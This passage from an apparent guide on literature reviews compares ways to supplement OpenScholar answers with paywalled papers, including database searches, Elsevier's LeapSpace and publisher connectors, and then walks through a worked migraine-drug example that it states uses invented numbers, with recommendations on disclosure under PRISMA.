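Most of the remedies avoid these open questions because a person reads the paper or the publisher has agreed to the use.

| Remedy | What it adds | Cost | Legal position | Can others repeat it? |
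|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database search beside OpenScholar | Titles and abstracts from most publishers | Free for PubMed; a subscription for Scopus or Web of Science | No special problem | Yes, from the search terms and date |
| Uploading papers to an AI tool | Any paper the user already has | The user's time and perhaps a fee | Depends on the paper's licence and the library's contract | Partly, from a list of the papers |
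| Agent with a library login | Whatever the library subscribes to | A subscription and the agent's running cost | Only if the contract allows it | Poorly, since results can change from run to run |
| Publisher's AI tool | Full text from that publisher and its partners | Usually an institutional subscription | Licensed | Poorly, since outsiders can't inspect the collection |
| Connector between a publisher and an AI company | Full text that the publisher chooses to include | Depends on the deal | Licensed | Poorly, for the same reason |
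| Author copies and interlibrary loan | One paper at a time, including very old ones | Free or a small fee, and a wait of hours to weeks | Normally fine for personal research | Yes, from the list of papers |

For most people, the best place to start is a database search. Scopus and PubMed list both free and paywalled papers, so their results show what OpenScholar may have missed. The user can then get the important papers through a library or by writing to the authors. Authors often send an accepted manuscript instead of the published version, so it is worth checking important numbers against the journal article if possible.

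Uploading makes sense when there are too many papers to read closely. An open licence such as Creative Commons Attribution normally allows it. For a subscribed article, the answer depends on the contract and the country, and a copy from interlibrary loan usually comes with a condition that it is for the reader's own study. Someone with programming skills could instead add the papers to a private copy of OpenScholar. In the notation used earlier, with **L** as the set of licensed papers, the system would then compute

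y, **C** = G(x, R(x, **D** ∪ **L**)).

The user can't publish the text of **L** but can publish a list of its DOIs. Another researcher with the same subscriptions could then rebuild the collection, and anyone could run the question on **D** alone to see how the licensed papers changed the answer.

An agent with a library login is the most powerful of these options where the contract allows it. In the Spanish plume test, a login roughly doubled the number of articles that Codex found. But the user should get the library's written permission, because having a login does not mean being allowed to automate it. ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's credentials after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. Brinsa notes that the court counted the attempt against ROSS to the extent that good faith matters in fair use.

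### What Elsevier's LeapSpace covers

LeapSpace, Elsevier's AI research assistant, is a good example of what a publisher can offer that Ai2 can't. Elsevier launched it on 21 January 2026 with more than 18 million full-text articles and books, according to the press release *LeapSpace goes live* (2026). Worlock (2026) reports in *Elsevier Expands LeapSpace With Agentic AI Tools* that the total was over 20 million by July. That is about twice the estimated number of full papers in OpenScholar's datastore, although Elsevier's figure includes books. LeapSpace also has more than 100 million abstracts from Scopus, about as many as Asta has.

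Elsevier says in *Inquire about LeapSpace today, the research-grade AI workspace* that it licenses "selected" full text from other publishers and doesn't use it to train language models. When an answer draws on one of these publishers' articles, the user sees a short extract and a link to the publisher's site, where only subscribers can read the rest. A user without a subscription can therefore get an answer based on the full text but can check it only against the extract.

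The agreements can cover articles going back up to 25 years, so articles that partners published before about 2001 may be available only as abstracts. Researchers tracing the history of an idea would still need to look for the full papers themselves.

The choice of partners matters even more. In May 2026, University of Pécs Library's *Elsevier LeapSpace* (2026) listed them as IOP, Emerald, Sage and the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Wiley, the main publisher of articles on the Spanish plume, is not on the list. Unless Wiley has since joined, a meteorologist using LeapSpace would probably have only the abstracts of most of Wiley's articles on the topic.

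Some researchers may already have LeapSpace without knowing it, because universities that paid for Elsevier's previous tool, ScienceDirect AI, keep access under their current subscription, according to Elsevier's *2026 roadmaps* (2026). Users can also upload their own documents, according to Elsevier's help page *What content does LeapSpace use?* (2026), but being able to upload another publisher's article doesn't give them the right to share it.

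AI companies can also license papers directly. In 2024, Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced a deal that gave Microsoft access to its academic content for an initial fee of more than $10 million. Such deals can improve a model's general knowledge without letting users search the papers or see which one supports a claim. Connectors are more useful for literature reviews because they let an AI assistant search a publisher's content while answering a question. One example is Wiley's Scholar Gateway, which Anthropic announced as a connector for Claude in October 2025. For a review of the Spanish plume, Scholar Gateway alone could be more useful than LeapSpace.

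The pirate website Sci-Hub launched a chatbot in 2026 that answers questions from its database of papers, according to India's JGU Library. Courts in several countries have ordered Sci-Hub to shut down, as TBS Graduates' *Sci-Hub’s new AI chatbot reignites debate over academic piracy* reports, so the chatbot is not a lawful way to bring in paywalled papers.

### More closed text or a collection that others can inspect

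Licensed tools have an advantage for questions that depend on closed papers. If the largest trial of a drug was published in an Elsevier journal, LeapSpace can use the paper's results section, while OpenScholar has at most the abstract. A doctor deciding on a treatment has good reason to prefer the tool with the full paper, even if nobody outside Elsevier can examine its index.

OpenScholar's advantage is that other researchers can find out why it gave an answer. They can check whether its datastore contains a particular paper, change the ranking and run the question again. WING reports that Kan, the Singapore researcher mentioned earlier, also told *Science* that publishing open-source research of this kind is very important because others can replicate it. An exact rerun requires the 8B model, the same version of the datastore and saved results from the two live searches, because Semantic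 Scholar and the web change constantly. The GPT-4o version also depends on a model that OpenAI controls.

Critics worry that publishers' tools split the literature by owner. In *There Is More to Reliable Chatbots Than Providing Scientific References* (2024), a guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a physicist tested Scopus AI, an earlier Elsevier product. The physicist asked it what electromagnons are, a subject connected to their doctoral thesis, and it replied that its sources didn't mention them directly. In a passage that Digital Scholarship reprints, the physicist argues that AI tools "amplify existing imbalances in access to scholarly text", because a publisher with exclusive rights to a text can use it in its own tools.

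The test is from early 2024 and provides little evidence of how well LeapSpace works. The argument about ownership still applies, though partnerships between publishers weaken it. Suppose a topic has 100 papers, of which Elsevier published 25, its partners 20 and other publishers 55. If 15 of those 55 are open access, LeapSpace could have at most 60 papers in full. Elsevier published a quarter of the literature but would supply 25 of the 60 full texts, or 42%. Elsevier says its ranking is publisher-neutral, but even a neutral ranking can't choose full-text passages from the 40 papers that LeapSpace has only as abstracts.

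OpenScholar favours open papers for the same reason. The two tools' collections have different gaps, so asking both the same question is an easy check. Even if the answers agree, papers that neither tool has in full could contradict them, so a database search is still worthwhile.

### From an OpenScholar answer to a supplemented review

The migraine drug from earlier can illustrate the whole process. All the numbers are invented. A user asks OpenScholar whether the drug prevents migraine and is safe. The answer, which cites five trials, is that the drug prevents about 1.5 migraine days a month, makes headaches less severe and is well tolerated, and that no trial has lasted longer than three months.

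1. **List the likely gaps.** The user looks up the five trials and finds that four are open and one is paywalled, so OpenScholar had only the abstract of the fifth. The datastore's cut-off date makes the statement about the length of trials doubtful, and the claim about safety may rest on that abstract alone.
2. **Search a subscription index.** The user searches Embase, a medical database, for the drug's generic and brand names together with "migraine", and repeats the search in PubMed. Neither search has an open-access filter. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, the user has eight trials, three of which are not in OpenScholar's answer.
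3. **Fetch the closed papers that matter most.** The databases give the number of patients in each trial, so the user can start with the largest.

| Trial | Access | Patients | Migraine days prevented per month | In OpenScholar's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small trials | Open | 400 in total | 1.5 on average | Yes |
| Trial A, 2019 | Paywalled | 400 | 0.2 | From the abstract only |
| Trial B, 2025 | Paywalled | 250 | 0.8 | No |
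| Trial C, 2009 | Paywalled | 60 | Not yet known | No |
| Trial D, 2012 | Paywalled | 40 | Not yet known | No |

The open trials include 400 of the 1,150 patients, or 35%. The university subscribes to the journal that published trial A, and trial B's lead author emails a copy. Adding these two trials raises the share to 91%. The user requests trials C and D through interlibrary loan.

Weighting the results by the number of patients, a rough substitute for a proper meta-analysis, gives

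(400 × 1.5 + 400 × 0.2 + 250 × 0.8) / 1,050 = 0.84 days a month,

which is little more than half of what OpenScholar reported. Suppose the drug is worth taking only if it prevents at least one migraine day a month. Trials C and D would have to average 2.7 days to raise the overall result to 1, far more than the 1.5 days in the open trials. The user can reasonably write a first version of the review without waiting for them. A full systematic review would still need both.

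4. **Revise the claims.** The user checks each sentence of the original answer against the full papers.

| OpenScholar's claim | Revised claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The drug prevents about 1.5 migraine days a month | It prevents about 0.8 days, and the largest trial found almost no effect | Trials A and B |
| It makes headaches less severe | Kept, with a note that this was a secondary outcome in trial A | Full text of trial A |
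| Patients tolerate it well | In trial A, 12% of patients stopped because of dizziness | Full text of trial A |
| No trial has lasted longer than three months | Removed, because trial B lasted a year | Published after the datastore's cut-off |

5. **Record what changed.** The user saves the original answer, the search terms, the list of eight trials and the table of revisions. A reader can then see how much of the final review came from OpenScholar and which closed papers changed it.

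The user could have given trials A and B to a language model instead of reading them, if their licences allowed it. The user would still need to check the numbers by hand.

### What a review should disclose

Readers can judge how complete an AI-assisted review is only if its author reports what the software could search. A short table would be enough for the migraine review.

| What to report | Entry for the migraine review |
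|---|---|
| Tool and version | OpenScholar, private copy, 8B model |
| Question and date | The exact question; 1 December 2026 |
| Collection and cut-off date | peS2o version 3, papers up to October 2024, live searches on |
| Supplementary searches | Embase and PubMed, 2 December 2026, with full search terms and no open-access filter |
| Access status of the eight trials | Four open and two paywalled, all read in full; two paywalled and not yet obtained |
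| Changes to the AI answer | Three claims revised and one removed |

The access entry should state what someone actually read, because readers will otherwise assume every paper in the reference list was available in full. If the review cites a paper based only on its abstract, the author should say so beside the citation.

Most of these entries are already standard in systematic reviews. Under PRISMA 2020, the most widely used reporting guideline, authors should name every source they searched, with the date of the last search, and give the full search strategy for each database, including any filters. They should also give details of any automation tools used to select studies or collect data. The PRISMA flow diagram has a box for "reports not retrieved", where trials C and D belong until the reviewers obtain them. PRISMA-S, an extension from 2021, covers the search in more detail.

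These guidelines predate OpenScholar, so they don't cover which full texts an AI tool could read. PRISMA-trAIce, a checklist that researchers proposed in 2025, adds reporting items for AI. That same year, Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for evidence reviews said in a joint statement on AI that authors are responsible for the whole review, including any part that AI produced, and asked them to report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements.

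Authors who use LeapSpace, Asta or other hosted tools usually can't name a fixed version of the collection because the provider keeps updating it. The best substitute is to save the full answer with its citations and extracts on the day of the search, as far as the tool's terms allow.
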